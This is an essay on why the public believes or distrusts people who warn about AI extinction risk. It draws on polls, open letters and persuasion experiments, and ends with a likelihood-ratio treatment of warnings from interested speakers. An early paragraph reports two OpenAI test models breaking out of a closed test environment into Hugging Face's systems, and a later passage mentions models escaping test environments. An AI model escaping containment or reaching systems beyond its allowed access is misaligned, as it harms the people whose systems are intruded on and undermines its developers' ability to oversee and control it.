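# Trust, tone and the credibility of people who warn about AI risk

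## Who warns about AI risk, and what makes a speaker credible

Since 2023 a growing number of people have warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe and lasting harm. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Some of the speakers run or work for the companies that build the most capable systems, or used to. Others come from universities, campaign groups and legislatures. Few listeners can check the claims, because the machines do not exist yet or only a company's own staff can examine them. Most people therefore have to decide how far to believe the speaker. Communication researchers use the term "source credibility" for how far listeners believe a speaker, as distinct from how good the argument is.

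The people who know most about advanced AI are also the people whose motives are easiest to question. An incident in July 2026 illustrates how much outsiders can miss. Two models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its internal tests. One of the two models was a research system that OpenAI had never released. Outsiders could see the attack, but OpenAI had to explain where it came from. OpenAI also has investors, rivals and products to sell, so a listener who hears one of its employees call AI dangerous may reasonably wonder who gains.

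### Company insiders and community insiders

In this debate, "insider" can mean two kinds of people. A company insider works or has worked for a firm that builds advanced AI. A community insider is one of the researchers, campaigners, funders and writers in the AI safety community, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether or not an AI company pays them. Many community insiders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money or time can do the most good, or to the rationalists, a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and who took an early interest in the dangers of AI.

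People doubt company insiders first because of their financial interests. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, reasons that firms that have raised such vast sums must be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology able to end civilisation. He does not deny the danger, but argues that a true warning can still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker means it to.

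*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a blogger with many rationalist readers, describes three suspicions about why AI companies warn of risk. The companies may be hyping their product, drawing attention away from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that leave the market to a few large, well-connected firms. The blogger rejects all three, partly because of what Sam Altman and Dario Amodei said before they ran AI companies. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Amodei, now chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was debating the same danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology. This record is good evidence against the claim that company heads invented the fear to sell software, but it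 doesn't address Serazio's version of the suspicion, in which a sincere warning still sells the product.

Critics of community insiders doubt their judgement more than their sincerity. An AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), lists accusations that effective altruism is cult-like and alarmist, and that it ranks good causes in a dispassionate way that strikes critics as out of touch. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Josh Marshall, who edits an American political news site, describes the same doubt in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He finds the popular versions of these philosophies largely absurd, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people who predict disaster hold them. But he adds that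 AI would not be safe just because the people warning about it held absurd beliefs.

Money also bears on the credibility of both sides. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among effective altruism's wealthy adherents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is pushing for tougher regulation. Among the sceptics, Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten.

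Many people are insiders in both senses. Marshall observes in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that the same circles are everywhere among both the people developing AI and the people warning about it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who also works at Anthropic. A listener can distrust such a speaker over both money and philosophy. Giving up a salary may settle the question of money, but it doesn't change the speaker's philosophy.

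### The speakers and their open statements

The best-known speakers are company heads, especially Dario Amodei. Among current staff, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The most prominent former employee is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post in which he insisted, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon claimed to know what executives and senior researchers say in private, which outsiders don't. He also spent formative years among London's rationalists, so he is an insider to both the AI companies and the rationalist community.

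The university scientists who warn about AI risk include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a campaign group, argued in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligent AI with today's methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Fewer politicians give such warnings, but Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, does.

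People move between these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto and one of the most cited voices on extinction, worked at Google until 2023. Astral Codex Ten counts him among the experts without a company tie, which has been true only since he left.

Three open statements come up repeatedly. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Early on, The Decoder found three researchers from Google's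 DeepMind on the list and nobody from OpenAI, so most of the famous signatories were asking other people to stop.

That changed within ten weeks. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of the leading laboratories (Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis) as signatories, together with Hinton and Bengio, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Lieu also signed, according to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement did not call for any particular action. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) questioned in a headline whether it was all a marketing ploy.

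"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, was signed only by company employees. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

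According to a count that thezvi reprints, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates. Still, the letter is evidence about the people who chose to sign, nearly half of them from one company, and a first-day count is weak evidence of what other staff think.

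The letter's wording was also a compromise. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, complained that readers would take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean current problems with models escaping their test environments, while signatories meant the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the vagueness was deliberate but defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. Anyone who treats the letter as testimony can point to many expert signatures but can't tell from the text how worried each signer is.

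A signatory's independence from AI companies may not last. Two of the 2026 signatories, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, signed the 2023 extinction statement as professors at Berkeley. By 2026 Dragan was in charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Song was a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

A speaker's credibility depends on expertise, which is whether they know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether they will tell it as they see it. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, a credible source needs both. The textbook's example is an experiment that two Yale psychologists ran early in the nuclear age.

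Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether the same text persuades more people under a trusted name than under a distrusted one. Students in a Yale history course first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of many authors and publications. Five days later, an experimenter came to class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles. The articles covered the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the blame for a steel shortage, the future of cinemas, and whether anyone could build a workable atomic submarine at that time.

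Each article had a "yes" version and a "no" version, which used essentially the same facts and ended with the name of a source. Some students read a submarine article attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory behind the first atomic bomb. Others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In the earlier survey, 93.7% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*. Each booklet attributed two articles to trusted sources and two to distrusted ones. The students answered the opinion questions again right after reading, and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse.

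Hovland and Weiss counted the readers who moved towards an article's position and subtracted those who moved away.

| Net share of readers who moved towards the article | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| All four topics, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| All four topics, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Atomic submarine, straight after reading | 36.0% (Oppenheimer) | 0.0% (*Pravda*) |
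| Atomic submarine, four weeks later | 20.0% (Oppenheimer) | 13.9% (*Pravda*) |

The students had learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct, but distrust made them less likely to accept what they read. The size of this effect depended a good deal on the topic, and on cinemas the distrusted gossip columnist was even slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

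After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their overall advantage. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people remember what they read but stop associating it with its author, so they no longer have their original reason for rejecting it. Psychologists argued about this for decades.

The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. The readers were students at one university who had to read the articles. There was no neutral source for comparison, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made readers believe an article more or *Pravda*'s made them believe it less. Hovland and Weiss also picked sources that could plausibly have argued either side. They expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that one calls the other to mind, and MIRI is linked to the end of the world in this way.

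The study also cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of trustworthiness, because Oppenheimer had more of both than *Pravda* and the students rated only trustworthiness. In the AI debate, speakers often have one without the other. A company's chief scientist may know more than almost anyone about its systems and still have the most obvious reason to shade the truth.

Even the expertise is open to dispute, because knowing how to build AI differs from knowing what it will do to the world. Philip Ball complains in *Prospect* that the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger assumed that the makers know best. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) draw on the sociology of technology to argue that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

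O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them. Another 4% named alignment and control. In an earlier survey of conference authors, cited by Astral Codex Ten, over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The two results can both be right, because someone may think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the earlier survey because asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special insight into the future. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

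### Polls and experiments

A poll can show what people believe, whom they trust, and which of these attitudes tend to go together. But only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different speakers or messages can show whether the speaker or message affects what people believe.

Hovland and Weiss met this problem in an earlier study of an Army film. Soldiers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than soldiers who thought it informative, but perhaps suspicious people are simply harder to persuade by anything. The two psychologists therefore decided for themselves which name stood under which article. They were after what researchers now call a messenger effect, a change in belief caused by who delivers a message when the message stays the same. (They do not report how they allotted the booklets, so it is unclear whether chance alone decided who read what.)

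*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 attendees who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The attendees had chosen to come. No second audience heard the same case from someone else, so this study also cannot show how much of the rise was due to the speakers, the arguments, or simply spending an evening thinking about the subject.

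*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) randomly assigned participants to read one of five briefing packets. Four described either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain terms. The fifth, called "Doomsday", collected articles on severe risks to society. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. If readers of the human-like version change their answers more than readers of the plain one, the wording is the likely reason. To test the effect of the speaker instead, an experimenter would keep the wording fixed and change only the speaker's name.

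## How far the public trusts the people who warn about AI

In American polls conducted in September 2026, most people distrusted the heads of AI companies, and most also feared the danger that several of these leaders describe.

Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked the same national sample of adults about their trust in the leaders of AI companies and their concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders and 21% had some, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. On human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Since 74% had little or no trust and 73% were at least somewhat concerned, at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

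Some of the 73% may have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Two other polls that month had similar results. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most doubted that the companies would manage AI responsibly.

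### How many people believe the danger is real

The most detailed American figures on extinction come from a poll that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It began the day after Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together, and shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 adults who answered online thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report on the same poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

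Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than two thousand people in each country. Across those countries and the United States, the share who saw at least a moderate risk ran from 55% to 65%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The share who thought destruction almost certain averaged 12%, and was higher among Americans.

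Other pollsters have asked different questions and found far fewer believers. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI. In a separate survey of several Western countries, YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

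| What people were asked to judge | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | US adults, September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | US adults, March 2026 | 41% |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
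| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | US adults, September 2026 | 17% |
| Robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | Several Western countries | 9–16% |

Some of these polls were taken before a summer of AI incidents and others after it, but the wording probably accounts for much of the spread. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, which is why they buy fire insurance. "Moderate risk" also has no number attached, so one respondent may mean 5% and another 40%. In the Western survey, AI competed with nuclear war, which 53% to 65% of people picked. The Public First question therefore supports the claim that "most Americans believe AI may wipe us out", but every question in the table contradicts the claim that most of them expect it to happen.

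Belief in the danger also had little political influence, at least before the autumn. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Jain's title attributes this to not caring, but it could equally be helplessness. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

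Fear of AI and distrust of technology executives were already widespread among voters more than three years before the warnings of September 2026. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

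Those warnings may not have moved opinion much, either. In February 2026, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published on 8 October, 64% said it was developing too fast. The comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. Still, one might have expected a bigger change, since 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

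### Whether people take the warnings for marketing

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents to a Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are a loud minority and that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

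Since 26% chose "marketing stunt", the suspicion common among commentators, that the warnings are advertisements, was not the majority view a few days after the most publicised warnings of the year. But the other 74% did not necessarily all think the leaders were sincere. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have suspected a different motive, such as a wish to write the rules for the whole industry. Landymore gives neither the exact question nor the other answers on offer.

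Americans do see AI companies as self-interested in other respects. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in mid-May why AI companies and developers encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also said they wanted to advance science and medicine or to make people's tasks simpler. So the typical respondent saw mixed motives. But the question was about why companies promote AI, and someone who thinks they do so out of greed may still think their warnings are honest, since warnings would seem to hurt sales.

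### Company heads, businesses and government

Distrust is just as common when pollsters name individual executives. CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted various technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that distrust was highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, at 81%, and lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%. About 76% distrusted Amodei, compared with around 70% for Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

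Polls disagree on how Amodei, the best-known company head who warns about AI, compares with other company heads. His poor showing in the poll above might suggest that warnings reduce trust in the speaker, but another poll reverses the order. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters of all ages from 2 to 4 May 2026. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from Veleonis, the consultancy that published the survey with co/efficient, reports net ratings of −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg.

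Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust in the CNBC poll add up to 100%, with no "don't know" answers, so young people who had never heard of an executive probably said they didn't trust him. Many will not have heard of Amodei, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used OpenAI's ChatGPT and only 6% used Anthropic's Claude. Both polls also came before his September essay. This evidence doesn't show whether his warnings have increased or reduced trust in him.

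The public trusts businesses in general little more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. British opinion looks similar, though the measure is less precise. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons told YouGov they were not fans of the AI giants.

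Public distrust extends beyond the companies to the government. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the co/efficient survey, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, although 58% wanted more federal regulation. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's record on it.

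People seem willing to rely on outside experts. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the CNBC poll, 36% of young adults wanted an independent expert body to set the rules for AI, nearly as many as the 40% who preferred the federal government. Neither question covered whether people would believe such experts when they warned of a catastrophe.

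### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best evidence on scientists comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), a study run with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers used a probability panel, which recruits its members at random instead of taking volunteers. They asked 1,555 US adults about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024, and 1,716 in February 2025. They compared the results with a November 2023 survey of 1,538 people about climate scientists.

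Respondents rated each kind of science on 13 items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The items cover five factors: whether scientists seem credible, prudent and unbiased, whether science corrects its own errors, and whether it benefits people. In the table below, a higher score is always more favourable.

| Factor | Item, in short | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
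|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| | Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| | Don't cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| | Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Lack of bias | Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| | Overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
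| Benefit | Benefits the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| | Benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Self-correction | Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| | Scientists take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| | Fraud gets prevented | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Americans rated AI scientists only 0.26 points below other scientists on competence, but 0.52 points below on shared values and 0.59 on trustworthiness, the largest gap in the table. They seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject, but to be less sure of their honesty and aims. But they thought AI scientists were barely more arrogant than other scientists, and barely more likely to cut corners or let fraud through.

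Americans in 2025 gave AI scientists an average score of 2.97 for trustworthiness, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average American was undecided about them rather than hostile. That looks much milder than the 74% who distrust AI company leaders. People may well trust the scientists more than the leaders, but the two surveys are hard to compare because they were 19 months apart and offered different answer options. "AI scientist" is also a broad label that covers both a professor like Yoshua Bengio and an Anthropic employee like Evan Hubinger, and Walter and colleagues did not ask about academic and company scientists separately.

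The lowest score of all, 2.33, concerns unintended consequences. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a later survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from using AI in science and technology, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. The item on unintended consequences is an awkward measure of a speaker's credibility because it is close to what people who warn about AI assert. Someone who fully believed Bengio or Hubinger would have to give AI science a low score on it.

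Politics made little difference to these ratings. Liberals rated AI science only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 points for science in general and 1.32 for climate science. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in people's views of AI science, 17% for science in general and 31% for climate science. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI had not become a partisan subject, "at least yet".

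Polls from 2026 suggest that a political divide is opening in views of AI's danger. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Public First poll found a smaller gap, with about 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. None of these questions were about scientists, so they don't show whether ratings of AI scientists have split in the same way.

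### Distrusted speakers and a believed warning

Many people, then, distrust AI leaders but believe their warning about extinction. Hovland and Weiss's experiment suggests that a public this distrustful would discount the warning, as the Yale students at first discounted *Pravda*.

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "trust", which can mean trust in someone's conduct or in their honesty. The CNBC pollsters asked whether executives would act responsibly on AI, and Gallup asked whether businesses would use it responsibly. Both questions concern conduct, and a person can think a company head reckless and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous. Amodei's account of the public mood also concerns conduct. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), he called hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people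 always suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

Differences in question wording can't fully explain why people fear AI but distrust the leaders who warn about it. Quinnipiac asked about trust in AI leaders without specifying what for, and 45% of respondents had none. Some of them must have come to fear AI without relying on those leaders' warnings, perhaps through films, news of AI incidents or other speakers. Others may fear AI because they distrust the people who build it, or distrust those people because they fear AI, and a poll can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

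The polls also leave out many of the people who warn about AI. None measures trust in the AI safety community as such, and none compares how far the same respondents trust a professor, a company head, a former employee and a campaigner to tell the truth about AI risk. The 74% in Quinnipiac's poll therefore applies to Altman, Amodei and their peers, and doesn't show how far Americans trust Bengio, Coxon or Nate Soares.

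## How listeners discount a warning from someone with a stake

When Dario Amodei warns that AI could end in catastrophe, a listener can explain the warning in several ways. The danger may be real, years inside AI companies may have distorted his picture of it, or his company, Anthropic, may gain when people fear AI. The more plausible either of the last two explanations seems, the less the warning counts as evidence of danger.

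### Distorted knowledge and distorted speech

The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this idea in 1978. They proposed that listeners ask why a speaker takes a position, and that two suspicions can weaken the message. Listeners may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has skewed what he or she believes, or a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker is not being fully truthful, perhaps to please the audience.

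In the experiment described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes might put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones might leave the local river permanently polluted. The researchers described the dispute so that participants would start out neutral. Participants then received part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always sided with the environment.

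The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. He had past ties either to industry or to environmental groups. His listeners were either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who made their living from tourism.

Participants thought a lawyer with environmental ties was sincere but doubted that he saw the matter accurately, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer with industry ties who took the same position. When the lawyer was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere and were again less persuaded.

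Wood explains these results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, people are less likely to attribute a statement to the facts when they see another plausible cause for it. Under the augmentation principle, they are more likely to do so when the speaker had reasons not to make the statement. If a lawyer with industry ties tells company workers that protecting the river must come first, people infer that the facts were strong enough to outweigh the influence of his background and his audience.

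In several other experiments, speakers who argued against their expected side seemed more honest, expert and impartial, and persuaded more people. But Wood notes that the effect did not always appear. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected position seemed slightly less credible than one about whom the audience had no expectations, but was equally persuasive. So part of the difference between speakers who take the expected side and those who don't may be a bonus for surprising people, and the penalty for a visible interest may be smaller than it looks.

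The bonus may also depend on the listener's existing opinion. Participants in the mayoral experiment had no firm view to defend. Wood predicted that people who strongly disagreed with a message would think the speaker biased whatever his background, because they wouldn't accept the facts as a plausible reason for his saying it. If she was right, someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd will look for a hidden motive even when the speaker has no visible one.

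### Honest but biased

When a father says his daughter is the best player on the team, listeners don't think he is lying, but they don't take his word for it either. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) argues that earlier researchers may have confused bias, which it defines as skewed perception, with untrustworthiness, which it defines as dishonesty. Two of the paper's experiments clarified the distinction. In three further studies, a speaker who seemed biased lost credibility and persuaded people less, beyond any effect of seeming dishonest, ignorant or unlikeable.

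A speaker who proves his or her sincerity has therefore answered the suspicion of dishonesty, but not the suspicion of error. When Jacob Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, he was denying a reporting bias. His denial would not reassure a listener who thinks that London's rationalists and his colleagues at Anthropic talked one another into a false belief. The 26% of Americans who told pollsters that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt were also judging the leaders' honesty. Some of the others may have thought the leaders were honest but mistaken.

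A source's expertise does not cancel the effect of their apparent bias. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which people estimated the value of imaginary used cars. Participants saw the car's "blue book" value (a standard guide price), estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. Birnbaum and Stegner varied how much these sources knew about cars and whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A source's friendship with the buyer or seller affected participants' judgements more when the source was an expert.

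According to their model, this happens because people first correct an estimate for the friend's likely bias and then decide how much weight to give the corrected figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guide price is $4,000 and a friend says the car is worth $5,000. The participant subtracts $600 if the speaker is the seller's friend, but adds $600 if the speaker is the buyer's friend, who would be expected to guess low.

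| Who says $5,000 (invented numbers) | Corrected estimate | Final value if the friend knows little (weight 0.2) | Final value if the friend is a mechanic (weight 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the seller | $4,400 | $4,080 | $4,240 |
| Friend of the buyer | $5,600 | $4,320 | $4,960 |

The friend's loyalty changed the final value by $240 when he knew little about cars and by $720 when he was a mechanic. By the same logic, a listener has more reason to ask about the interests of OpenAI's chief scientist than about those of its receptionist. But even the seller's friend raised the value above the guide price, so correcting for his bias did not mean ignoring him.

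### How large the discount should be

A smoke-alarm salesman profits when people fear fire, and houses do burn down. His interest matters only because he might talk about fires just as much if they were rare. Probability theory expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(warning if the danger is serious) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

To update a belief after a warning, a listener multiplies the odds by a ratio: the probability that the speaker would warn if the danger were serious, divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. A university scientist with little to gain would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were not. The ratio is 4.5, so the scientist's warning raises the odds to 4.5 to 9, or a 33% chance. Suppose a company head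 would also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious, but with probability 0.6 if it were not, because warnings help the company. The ratio is then 1.5, so the company head's warning raises the listener's estimate only to 14%.

Those numbers are invented, as are all the others in this table. The last column gives the listener's belief if the speaker keeps quiet.

| Speaker | P(warning if serious) | P(warning if not) | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
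|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has little to gain or lose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% | 1% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Warns equally often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Loses from warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7% |

Someone who stands to lose by giving a warning will usually keep quiet, even about a serious danger. When such a person does warn, the warning is therefore unusually strong evidence, which is the augmentation principle.

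At the other extreme, if a speaker would warn equally often whether or not the danger was serious, the listener's estimate stays at the original 10%. So "they would say that anyway" is a good reason to ignore a warning, but not to conclude that AI is safe. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was not serious.

Knowledge bias and reporting bias both raise the second probability, the chance of a warning when the danger is not serious. A company head might warn without good reason because he is sincerely wrong or because he is lying, and the listener's calculation is the same in either case.

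Many warnings add less evidence than their number suggests if the same interest or culture produced them all. Two independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a listener's belief from 10% to 20%. If the second speaker warns only because the first one did, belief rises only to 14%. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 share employers and, in many cases, friends, so a listener shouldn't count their 1,324 signatures as 1,324 separate pieces of evidence.

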